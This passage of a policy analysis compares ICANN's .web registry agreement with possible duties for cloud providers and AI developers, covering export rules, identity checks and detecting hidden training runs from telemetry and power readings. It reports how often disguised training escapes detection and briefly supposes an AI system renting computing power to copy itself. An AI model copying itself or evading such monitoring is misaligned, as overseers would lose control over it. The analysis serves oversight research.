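The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation, lists it on its *Remote Access Security Act* page as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

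Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help providers that already wanted to report a customer, but it would give the others no obligation to pass on to their customers.

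### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, within days of its release, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

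Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as based in one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

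Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach it, by the company's published figures. At 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for training, those chips would need more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in Biden's order. The new threshold is therefore far lower, though it measures the capacity a customer can use at one time rather than the total calculations performed.

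Splitting the capacity between sites does not avoid the licence requirement if the sites are linked to work as one. An operator that starts serving such customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Operators that already served them before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". That threat fits the limits of export licensing, which can withhold only future shipments once the chips are in place. Morrison Foerster adds that some of the bureau's statements about the legality of older arrangements are open to challenge.

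Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. For overseas data centres with advanced American chips, this is in practice a know-your-customer duty, but it mostly concerns whether the customer is ultimately Chinese or from another listed country. The rule does not govern how safely a developer trains a model, and it barely affects developers from California or France.

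The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so on its face it also does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States. Wiley's briefing concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud computing exemption without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that the chips will end up in other countries. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, which has an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

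### Operating conditions for one data centre

For cloud providers, the closest equivalents to a registry agreement are the conditions that governments attach to large chip exports, and most of these conditions are private.

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the companies announced a binding assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft has described its commitments on security and responsible use in general terms, but the full text is not public. In November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish. American export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, whereas anyone can read Verisign's agreement for .web.

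The most detailed public terms concern China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, Commerce agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power to China and Macau case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. To qualify, an exporter must supply several things that concern the data centre receiving the chips:

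- a description of how the operator will check its customers, so that military users and other barred parties cannot get remote access;
- a list of planned remote customers that are in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
- confirmation that the operator or its cloud customers will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone Commerce does not already know about, unless it gives permission;
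- confirmation that they will not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips;
- a description of the site's physical security.

Other conditions protect American buyers. For instance, total exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured by processing performance. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment.

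An exporter that does not provide the certification faces the old presumption of refusal, and in this respect the arrangement works like ICANN's. The conditions reach further than ICANN's, which stop at the registrant. They pass from the exporter to the data centre, then to its cloud customers, and then to anyone who wants a copy of a model those customers have trained.

However, the data centre's operator does not have to sign anything with Commerce. The exporter collects the operator's assurances and submits them, so a company such as Nvidia takes the registry's place and the cloud provider becomes a downstream operator. If the operator later breaks these assurances, Commerce can pursue the exporter or block further shipments, but it has no contract with the operator to enforce, whereas ICANN has one with each registrar.

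Every applicant has to meet these terms, just as every new registry has to accept ICANN's base agreement, but Commerce still decides each case and may attach further conditions to the licence. It expected about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for officials to review individually. Outsiders can read the general requirements but not the customer lists, security plans or finished licences, so they cannot judge how demanding the conditions are in practice. Almost all the published terms for the operator concern who may use the chips and what comes out of them, and none requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

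### Duties in Europe, Britain and China

European Union law regulates cloud providers mainly as infrastructure that others depend on. The NIS2 directive requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. It also requires domain registries and registrars to verify registrants' details, but does not require cloud providers to verify their customers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the companies that develop them, and hosting a model does not by itself make a cloud provider responsible for it. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor, which weakens any leverage providers have over AI developers.

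Britain takes a similar approach. Its 2018 network security regulations cover cloud services, and a bill to add large data centres was introduced in November 2025, but the rules' purpose is to keep services secure and running.

China comes closer. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies to obtain a customer's real identity before supplying certain internet services, and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide it. The law lists domain registration and cloud services in the same item. China therefore already has the basic identity check that the United States proposed in 2024, and it applies to customers of any size. But the law is aimed at fraud and does not require providers to report large training runs.

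### The case for know-your-customer rules

Egan and Heim borrow their scheme from banking. They propose that the US government require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable and potentially dangerous one. Providers would keep records, watch for fraud, report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and deny access where the government required it. The government could also forbid them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

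The threshold would be a total number of calculations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can estimate that total from chip-hours. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days use 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40% of top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, under a third of the threshold in Biden's order.

They argue that rented computing power is easier to control than exported chips. A buyer can combine exported chips into a large cluster that the seller never sees, whereas a provider can limit a customer's use or cut it off at any time. They also expect the scheme to show the government who is doing the most advanced work and to help it check whether leading developers keep their voluntary promises. They add that a provider that accepted only verified legal entities might stop an AI system from renting computing power to copy itself.

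Cost is a stronger objection to Commerce's 2024 proposal than to Egan and Heim's. Commerce's proposal covered foreign accounts of every size, and a provider cannot tell which accounts are foreign without asking everyone. Egan and Heim's threshold would spare nearly all customers, and checking who owns a company costs very little compared with the millions of dollars it spends on a training run. As training became more efficient, however, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have to keep falling, and it would cover many more customers. Egan and Heim want the government to review the figure regularly with industry, but regular review does not settle how many customers the scheme should eventually cover.

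On privacy, Egan and Heim reply that providers already know how much computing power each customer uses, so the scheme can work without looking at anything more sensitive. This answers concerns about usage data better than concerns about identity. Providers would hold more documents about who owns their customers, which thieves might want, and would send some of what they learned to the government. These harms seem minor for a large company training a frontier model, but they would be more serious for a dissident or journalist renting one server. A rule like China's would cover that person, whose computing use would be well below Egan and Heim's threshold.

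The worry about customers moving abroad is harder to answer. Egan and Heim raise it as an argument against a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds, which they think would reduce American companies' market share and push China to build its own supply. They expect targeted checks to do less damage, and they want other countries to adopt the same standards so that customers gain little by moving. The November 2026 rule partly removes the need for such an agreement, because it also covers American chips in foreign data centres. To escape the rule, a Chinese company has to find other chips, stay under the threshold or hide who owns it.

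A developer from anywhere else could still move to a foreign cloud to avoid an American know-your-customer rule. The largest developers are unlikely to move quickly because of their existing commitments. A smaller developer with a training run just above the threshold could leave much more easily, and the government is least likely to know about such a customer already.

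## Writing the conditions and passing them down the chain

Once a cloud provider is bound, someone still has to specify what it must do and what it must require of its customers. ICANN has written terms of this kind since 1999, and the .web agreement it signed with Verisign in July 2026 is a recent example. About a third of the agreement's 98 pages is the contract proper, and most of the rest is specifications, the numbered annexes that hold the technical and policy detail.

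Verisign signed an older form than new registries will. The application for .web dates from ICANN's 2012 round, and successful applicants in the current round will sign a form that ICANN's board approved on 12 March 2026. According to ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), the new form builds on the version that the board approved in January 2024. Its differences from Verisign's form matter little here because the text that ICANN (2026) published after the vote keeps the same duties to deposit data and report every month.

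An outsider could check Verisign's compliance with some terms much more easily than with others. Some terms set a number, some require a record, and some require good conduct.

### Performance that ICANN can measure

Specification 10 sets monthly service levels. The name service for .web, which tells lookup servers where to find example.web, must have no downtime. The registration interface, through which registrars create and change names, may be down for up to 864 minutes (14.4 hours) a month. .web's servers must also answer at least 95% of ordinary queries within half a second.

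The zero-downtime requirement applies to the servers as a group. Each server may be unavailable for up to 432 minutes a month, about 1% of the time, but the service counts as available while at least two servers respond. Verisign can therefore meet the target by running enough servers in different places.

The definitions around the figure make it usable. An answer that takes more than five times the permitted time counts as no answer. The service counts as down when at least 51% of ICANN's testing machines record it as unavailable, and planned maintenance counts as downtime. Without these details, ICANN and Verisign could agree on "no downtime" and still argue about whether slow answers in one region counted as downtime.

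### Records that ICANN or a successor could use

Verisign must deposit a full copy of its registration data with an independent escrow agent every Sunday, and either a full copy or the latest changes on every other day. The agent has 24 hours to check the format and completeness of each deposit and notify ICANN. It keeps each deposit for a year and must release the data to ICANN in specified circumstances, such as when the agreement ends.

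Verisign must also send ICANN a monthly report showing how many names each registrar manages and how many it has added or renewed. Anyone who identifies themselves can download the list of active .web names for free, as long as they don't use it for purposes such as mass marketing. Verisign must periodically check .web for DNS abuse, keep statistics on what it finds and how it responds, and give them to ICANN on request.

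Checking whether a deposit arrived by the 11:59 p.m. deadline doesn't require judging Verisign's intentions. The abuse statistics may be less useful, because the agreement doesn't define "periodically" or specify a method for finding abuse.

### The duty to act on abuse

Specification 6 requires Verisign to act on DNS abuse, and almost all the key terms of this duty call for judgement. Suppose someone reports that example.web hosts a fake bank login page. Verisign must confirm receipt of the report. If it "reasonably determines, based on actionable evidence" that someone is using the name for phishing, it must promptly take appropriate steps to help stop or disrupt the abuse. At a minimum, it must either send the evidence to the registrar or take direct action.

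The agreement lets Verisign suspend or delete names under its own anti-abuse policy, so it could take example.web offline. But the right response depends on how severe the harm is and who else would suffer. If the name belongs to a florist and criminals have broken into the website to put up a fake page, suspension would also take down the florist's online shop and e-mail, so it would be better for the florist's hosting company to remove the page.

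A rule requiring suspension within 24 hours would be easy to check, but it would penalize the florist as heavily as a criminal who had bought a name for phishing. The drawback of leaving room for judgement is that Verisign can meet the minimum by forwarding the evidence. If ICANN thinks that wasn't enough, it has to argue over what would have been prompt and appropriate.

Specification 11 adds other rules of conduct, which ICANN calls public interest commitments. Verisign must publish clear registration policies and follow them. If a domain ending is a generic word, its registry may not reserve all the names for itself and its affiliates.

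### What ICANN may not regulate

Verisign's agreement also binds it to future consensus policies, the rules that come out of ICANN's policy process. Few companies would sign such an open-ended promise without some protection, and Specification 1 provides it by limiting the subjects those policies can cover.

Consensus policies may cover the security and stability of the domain name system, registries' technical performance, the accuracy of registration data, and links between registries and registrars. They may also cover disputes over who should hold a name, "as opposed to the use of such domain names". For example, a policy could provide a way to decide which of two companies should have example.web, but not whether an article on the site is libellous. Consensus policies may not set Verisign's prices, change its fees to ICANN, alter the terms for renewing or ending the agreement, or loosen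 these limits.

The limits apply to policies that ICANN adopts later, not to what a registry can accept when it signs, so Specification 11 can require a ban on piracy and counterfeiting even though these concern how people use names. In theory a registry could refuse to sign, but it would then have no domain.

More broadly, ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating services that use domain names, or the content those services carry, beyond its technical mission. This limit took effect in October 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining oversight of the root. Critics had worried that governments and copyright owners would press whoever controlled the root to remove websites they disliked. The bylaws protect registry agreements already in force at that time, and later ones that don't differ materially from them, from challenge on this ground. The .web agreement can therefore keep its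 ban on piracy, although the ban comes close to regulating content.

ICANN has interpreted that ban narrowly. In 2015 Allen Grogan, then its head of contract compliance, argued in the article *ICANN Is Not the Internet Content Police* that courts and law enforcement should decide whether a website was illegal. In June 2024 ICANN's board went further and decided that agreements in the current round should exclude commitments that restrict content, even if applicants volunteer them.

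A rule-setter for AI would need a similar list of permitted subjects, because a cloud provider could hardly promise to pass on any rule that might be written later. The list could easily include identity checks, security and incident reports, and would obviously exclude rules about which political opinions a model may express. But ICANN's distinction between infrastructure and content is harder to apply to AI, because the danger from a model often lies in its answers, whereas the root zone is only a list of names and addresses. A list that excluded all rules about content would exclude a rule against helping people make nerve agents.

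### How a ban reaches the registrant

The flow-down clause in Section 3(a) of Specification 11 carries a ban from ICANN's contract with Verisign, through the registrars, to the registrant. The ban covers malware, abusive botnets, phishing, piracy, trademark and copyright infringement, fraud, deception, counterfeiting and anything else that breaks applicable law.

In this clause, Verisign promises that certain words will appear in other companies' contracts. It doesn't promise that registrants will behave, and section 3(a) doesn't oblige anyone to suspend those who misbehave. The duty to act comes from Specification 6 and, for registrars, from a matching term in their accreditation agreements with ICANN.

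The ban also covers more conduct than the duty to act does. A registrant who sells counterfeit handbags through example.web has broken its contract with the registrar. But counterfeiting isn't DNS abuse as ICANN defines it, so Specification 6 doesn't require Verisign to act. Verisign's main duty in that case is to take reasonable steps to investigate and respond if the police or another public authority reports illegal conduct. So ICANN passes down a very broad ban but demands action against only a short list of mostly technical harms. A rule-setter for AI would also have to choose which breaches providers must act on, because copying a ban into a contract takes almost no work and investigating every breach takes a great deal.

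### What keeps the clause in place

A flow-down clause is useful only if companies further down the chain can't leave it out. ICANN guards against this partly by letting Verisign sell .web names only through accredited registrars, which answer to ICANN directly under an accreditation agreement that ICANN's board approved in June 2013.

As a small exception, Verisign may give itself up to 100 names for running or promoting .web without going through a registrar. It must still follow the terms that registrants normally accept, and it is responsible to ICANN for doing so. A rule-setter could treat Google, Meta and SpaceX the same way when they train models on their own chips. They have no rental contract that could include the conditions, so they would be responsible directly to the rule-setter for meeting them.

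The December 2025 draft of ICANN's new agreement explicitly allows exceptions of this kind to the accredited-registrar rule. It also has special terms for brand domains, which are open only to one company, its affiliates and its trademark licensees. The registry of a brand domain may choose up to three accredited registrars and need not serve the others.

Verisign must use the same agreement with all .web registrars, so it can't waive the ban for a large registrar or impose a harsher version on a small one. It must give ICANN and the registrars at least 15 days' notice of any change to the agreement. If ICANN considers the change material or potentially material, Verisign must wait for approval. If ICANN doesn't respond within the 15 days, Verisign may treat the change as immaterial and go ahead. Changes that concern only the registration fee follow separate rules.

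Cloud providers have standard terms for ordinary customers but negotiate individually with the largest AI developers. A single agreement for everyone would be unrealistic because these developers' contracts run to tens of billions of dollars and cover particular buildings and chips. A more practical equivalent would be a uniform annex that every contract with a large AI customer would have to include unchanged, while the parties remained free to bargain over price and capacity.

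### Where the chain is weak

If the holder of example.web starts phishing, ICANN can't sue for breach of contract, because the holder has promised ICANN nothing. ICANN can put pressure only on Verisign or the registrar. It could have tried to secure the right to enforce registrants' contracts, since Verisign's contract with its escrow agent must name ICANN as a third-party beneficiary, meaning an outsider with the right to enforce a contract. Specification 11 doesn't require registrants' contracts to give ICANN that right.

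Victims are in an even weaker position. Someone who lost money to a fake bank page on example.web couldn't enforce Verisign's promise to act against phishing, because the agreement rules out any obligation to outsiders. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give the outsider that right, and a clause like this is strong evidence that they didn't. The victim could still sue the phisher or complain to ICANN.

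Daniel Balsam, an anti-spam campaigner, ran into this problem with a similar clause. He had won a judgment of more than $1 million over spam that advertised an adult website, but he couldn't collect it. He then sued Tucows, the registrar whose privacy service had hidden who was behind the domain name, relying on a term in ICANN's accreditation agreement that makes a registrant liable in some cases when it lets someone else use its domain name. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled against him because the agreement also denied rights to anyone who wasn't a party to it.

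A cloud scheme could give victims the right to sue. That would add enforcers who don't depend on a regulator's budget or willingness to act. But it would also expose providers to lawsuits over customers whose work they can't see, and many would probably respond by turning away small or unfamiliar developers. As a compromise, the scheme could give the right only to the rule-setter, as ICANN does with escrow, so that the rule-setter could enforce the conditions against developers it has no contract with.

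Resellers make the chain longer. Many people buy a domain name from a web-hosting company that resells for a registrar, and they may never deal with the registrar itself. ICANN's accreditation agreement keeps the registrar responsible and requires the reseller to use the same mandatory terms. But each extra company has to copy the terms correctly and pass on information when something goes wrong. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have extended identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services for a similar reason.

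The term that Balsam relied on could still be useful in contracts for computing power. In the 2013 version, a registrant that lets someone else use its domain name accepts liability for the harm that user causes, unless it reveals the user's identity and contact details within seven days to a person who presents reasonable evidence of actionable harm. A company that rented a cluster and sublet part of it could accept a similar term, requiring it to either identify the user or be liable for the damage. As Balsam's case shows, the drafters would have to specify who could enforce the term.

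### Five conditions for AI developers

A comparable set of terms for AI developers could be short. The following five terms, based on the .web agreement, illustrate what it might contain, though no government or cloud provider has adopted them in this form. A cloud provider would have to include them in its contract with any developer that rented more than a set amount of computing power.

- *Identity (measurable).* The developer gives the provider its legal name, its address and the names of those who ultimately own or control it. It corrects any change within seven days.
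- *Large training runs (measurable).* The developer reports any run that it expects to pass a published threshold before the run begins. It counts computing power from all providers and from its own chips, and it reports the final total within 15 days of finishing.
- *Security of model weights (partly measurable).* The developer encrypts stored weights, logs every access and requires two people to approve any copy that leaves the cluster. It also protects the weights adequately against the attackers most likely to want them, which is a matter of judgement.
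- *Published safety policy (mostly a matter of judgement).* The developer publishes a policy that explains which dangerous abilities it tests for, which results would make it delay or restrict a model, and who decides. It then follows the policy. Anyone can check that a policy exists, but not so easily whether it is good or whether the developer follows it.
- *Incident reports (partly measurable).* The developer reports serious incidents to the provider and the rule-setter within 72 hours of discovering them. These include theft of weights, loss of control over a model and serious harm that a model helped to cause. The deadline is measurable, but what counts as serious is a matter of judgement.

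The seven-day limit in the identity condition comes from the rule for registrants. A provider can check that the documents are complete and that the company exists, but it will be much harder to tell whether a named owner is fronting for someone else.

The condition on training runs needs definitions like those around "no downtime" in Specification 10. Drafters have to decide whether the total includes abandoned attempts, later training, or the computing power used to generate training data. The total also has to include computing from every provider the developer uses. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer that splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations equally among three clouds uses 4 × 10²⁴ on each. Each provider can check its own share, which is below the threshold, but only the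 developer knows the total.

For security, a rule-setter could replace much of the judgement with graded standards. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A contract could specify a level and list the measures that meet it. But a developer might complete the list and still leave an obvious weakness that nobody had thought to cover.

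The safety-policy condition resembles Verisign's duty to publish clear registration policies and follow them. Because the developer writes the policy, the cloud provider does not need to be an expert on dangerous AI abilities. However, the developer could publish a weak policy and still comply fully. A rule-setter could require certain contents, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but someone with the right expertise would still have to judge whether the tests were adequate.

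The .web agreement is least useful as a model for the incident-reporting condition. Verisign must tell ICANN's emergency staff when it declares an outage and must hand over its abuse statistics on request. Neither duty would cover a theft of registration data that left the servers running.

Some of these conditions overlap with existing law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The law also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Contractual conditions would be most useful for developers that such laws don't cover. A contractual reporting requirement would also inform the cloud provider, which might be able to preserve evidence or stop a stolen model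 from running on its machines.

### What Amazon and Google require

The public terms of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud contain little of this.

| Draft condition | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A valid e-mail address and means of payment | The customer is responsible for the account information it gives |
| Large training runs | No duty to report | No duty to report |
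| Security of weights | The customer must take appropriate steps to protect its own content | The customer is responsible for its passwords and must try to prevent unauthorised use |
| Published safety policy | None, though some uses of Amazon's AI services require a risk assessment | None, though a separate policy bans some uses of Google's generative AI services |
| Incident reports | No general duty | The customer must promptly report unauthorised use of its account or the services |

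Both companies also have acceptable-use policies, which are much closer to the ban in Specification 11. The 2021 version of Amazon's policy forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, child sexual abuse material, attacks on computer systems, spam, and the encouragement of violence, terrorism or other serious harm. Google's policy is similar and explicitly lists phishing and viruses. A developer that trained a dangerous model in secret, stored it carelessly and published no safety policy could comply with either policy as long as it broke no law and harmed nobody else's systems.

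ICANN requires the next company in the chain to copy a term into its own contracts, whereas Amazon and Google hold their customers responsible for everyone further down. Amazon's customer agreement makes a customer responsible for its users' compliance and requires it to cut off a user as soon as it learns of a violation. Google's customers agree not to let third parties break its acceptable-use policy.

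Holding a company responsible for its customers' conduct is simpler to write into a contract, and it doesn't depend on every company in a long chain copying a clause. But users may have promised nothing, and may learn of a rule only when their service stops. A scheme for AI could use both methods, making the developer answer to the provider for its customers' conduct and requiring it to tell those customers the rules.

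Large developers start from these public terms and negotiate their own contracts, which may add stricter security or reporting duties or waive some of the standard terms. Most of these contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how far the biggest developers already accept conditions like the five above.

### Where the chain stops

Suppose a developer rents chips from Google and sells access to its model through a programming interface, or API. A travel company uses the API to build a chatbot, and a traveller asks it about flights. ICANN's chain stops at the registrant, who has no duty under Specification 11 to bind visitors to a website. The AI chain could continue to the traveller, but most of the five conditions would make no sense if applied to them.

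| Draft condition | Developer | API customer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Full details, including owners | Basic details, with ownership checks for very heavy users | Ordinary account details, if any |
| Large training runs | Must report | Only if it trains large models itself | Does not apply |
| Security of weights | Applies in full | Only if it receives a copy of the weights | Does not apply |
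| Published safety policy | Must publish and follow it | Must follow the developer's rules on use | Must follow the rules that apply to users |
| Incident reports | Reports to the provider and the rule-setter | Reports to the developer | Can report problems but has no duty to |

Incident reporting is the condition with the strongest case for extending beyond the developer to its customers. The travel company may be the first to notice that its chatbot is giving customers' passport numbers to strangers. The developer's contract with the company would need to require it to report such incidents so that the information could pass back up the chain.

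Developers' own terms already pass some conditions down the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic hold business customers responsible for their users' compliance with acceptable-use rules. Anthropic also requires businesses that offer its models to the public as chatbots to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. This gives the API customer a duty that benefits the end user, even though the end user has no contract with Anthropic in this case.

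A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer can also sell API customers access to that developer's models. Amazon does both for Anthropic, selling access to its models through Amazon's own cloud. A provider in this position could put the conditions for API customers into its own sales contract instead of relying on the developer to pass them down.

If the developer publishes its weights, there may be no contract that can be enforced in practice. Meta tries to pass conditions down the chain by requiring anyone who redistributes its Llama models to include a copy of the licence, which incorporates rules on acceptable use. But Meta can't know everyone who has a copy or switch the copies off. Other developers release models under permissive terms such as the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. A condition meant to limit the risks of an open model would therefore have to bind the developer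 before release, for instance by requiring its safety policy to cover the decision to publish the weights.

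## Monitoring compliance

ICANN can check much of Verisign's work by using .web as any customer would. AI developers, however, train models inside data centres, and the public has nothing to examine until the developer releases the model, if it ever does. A rule-setter would therefore depend on what the cloud provider can observe and what the developer reveals.

### How ICANN tests a registry

ICANN runs test machines, called probes, in data centres in each of its geographic regions. Every minute, each probe sends a query to every public address of .web's name servers and times the answer. Every five minutes, other probes test the registration interface and the public lookup service for registration data.

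If only a few probes are working, a bad reading may come from a fault near the probes. ICANN requires at least 20 active probes to measure the name service, 10 for the lookup service, and five for the registration interface. With fewer, it discards the measurement and doesn't count a fault against Verisign.

Verisign could recognise the probes' queries and answer them faster than other queries, but the agreement requires it to treat them all alike. ICANN also has its own test registrar, which it can use to try out the registration interface. Verisign knows which transactions are tests because they carry a fixed identification number and are free, so the ban on special treatment relies partly on trust. But real registrars would probably complain if their service were much worse than the test registrar's.

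When the probes find that the name service has been down for 24 minutes in a week, ICANN's emergency staff must contact Verisign, share their evidence and help find the fault.

ICANN relies on records for everything its probes can't check. Verisign must send its reports within 20 days of the end of each month. ICANN, or a firm it hires, may also audit Verisign up to twice a year. It must give reasonable notice and list the kinds of documents it wants. With ten days' notice, it may also visit Verisign's sites during business hours. If two audits in a row find breaches, ICANN may audit every quarter. ICANN normally pays for audits, but Verisign must pay for one that concerns an underpayment of more than 5% of its fees in a quarter.

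An audit announced in advance works well for checking records that Verisign couldn't easily rewrite, such as the deposits its escrow agent holds, but less well for checking practices that staff could improve temporarily.

### What outsiders can learn about an AI developer

An inspector could probe a released model in much the same way, by opening an ordinary account, asking the model thousands of times for help with a forbidden task and recording the answers. A clause like ICANN's would bar the developer from giving the inspector's account a safer version. Probing would test some of the promises in a published safety policy, but it wouldn't reveal who had copied the model's weights, how large the last training run was or what the developer's unreleased models could do.

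Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These steps are voluntary, and Anthropic chose the measurements.

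Even an outside assessor with good access to a developer may be unable to publish much of what it finds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

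ICANN must also keep audit material secret if Verisign properly marks it as confidential. But ICANN can act on what it reads, while METR's main option is to publish. Secrecy would therefore matter less if the inspector worked for a rule-setter that could impose penalties, although the public would still have to trust the inspector's findings.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider already has some of the information a rule-setter would want. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the information by how close it comes to the customer's work.

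| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, payment card | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| The cluster as a whole | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
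| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Already hidden from the provider |

Billing records greatly narrow the search, because few customers rent tens of thousands of linked chips for months. Data on chip use and network traffic help show what those customers are doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. A model answering questions from the public has to exchange data with the internet constantly.

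Under one proposal, a provider would first list which of its clusters could train a frontier model. It would then ask each customer who rents one to declare what the cluster is for, compare the declaration with readings from the cluster, and ask questions if the two don't match. ICANN similarly combines Verisign's monthly reports with its own probes. A cloud rule-setter, however, would have to rely on the provider to do the checking, and the provider may have commercial reasons not to look very hard.

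### How well software recognises training

Researchers use the term "workload classification" for inferring what a computer is doing from such readings. The best result Heim and colleagues cited in 2024 was 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

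*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports better results than earlier work. The paper's software used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 test runs on nine kinds of chip, it correctly told training from other work 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the others.

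If a provider has 1,000 large jobs running and ten of them are training, then at those rates the software would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 jobs that aren't training, so three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. That is tolerable if a warning leads to a question for the customer, but much less so if it leads to suspension. Watching each job for longer should help, unless the software wrongly flags the same jobs every time.

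Rahman and Tajdari also tested their software against 20 families of disguise. On disguises that were not in its training data, it was right about 95% of the time on average, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. New hardware can also reduce accuracy. Software trained on one kind of data-centre chip worked well on others, but software trained on consumer graphics cards was often less accurate than a coin toss on data-centre chips. A provider would have to keep retraining the software as chips and training methods changed.

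The largest tests used eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. Jobs spread over several chips were the easiest to recognise, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method works at full scale.

All of this assumes the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips can't easily alter what the provider's systems record, but a company that owns its data centres could falsify readings before passing them to a regulator. Measuring electricity from outside the chip avoids some of this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a probe attached to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of readings, software could distinguish between training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

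Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre. If the operator wasn't hiding anything, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight ways of hiding training that they tested, only one regularly escaped detection in short observations, and monitoring for a full day still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, an operator using that disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power to get an equally good model.

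When developers train models on their own chips, a sealed power meter could track some of what a cloud provider tracks about its customers. A rule-setter would own the meter, as ICANN owns its probes. The evidence for this approach so far comes from one chip and a simulation.

### Counting calculations

If the duty to report applies only to training runs above a certain size, the provider has to recognise training and also estimate how many calculations the customer performed, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting".

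Take the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in President Biden's revoked order. An Nvidia H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, or about 40% of its top speed. The sum is then:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million ÷ 20,000 chips ≈ 3,470 hours, or about 145 days

At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. Any provider would notice a customer of that size, but billing records don't show how fast the chips ran.

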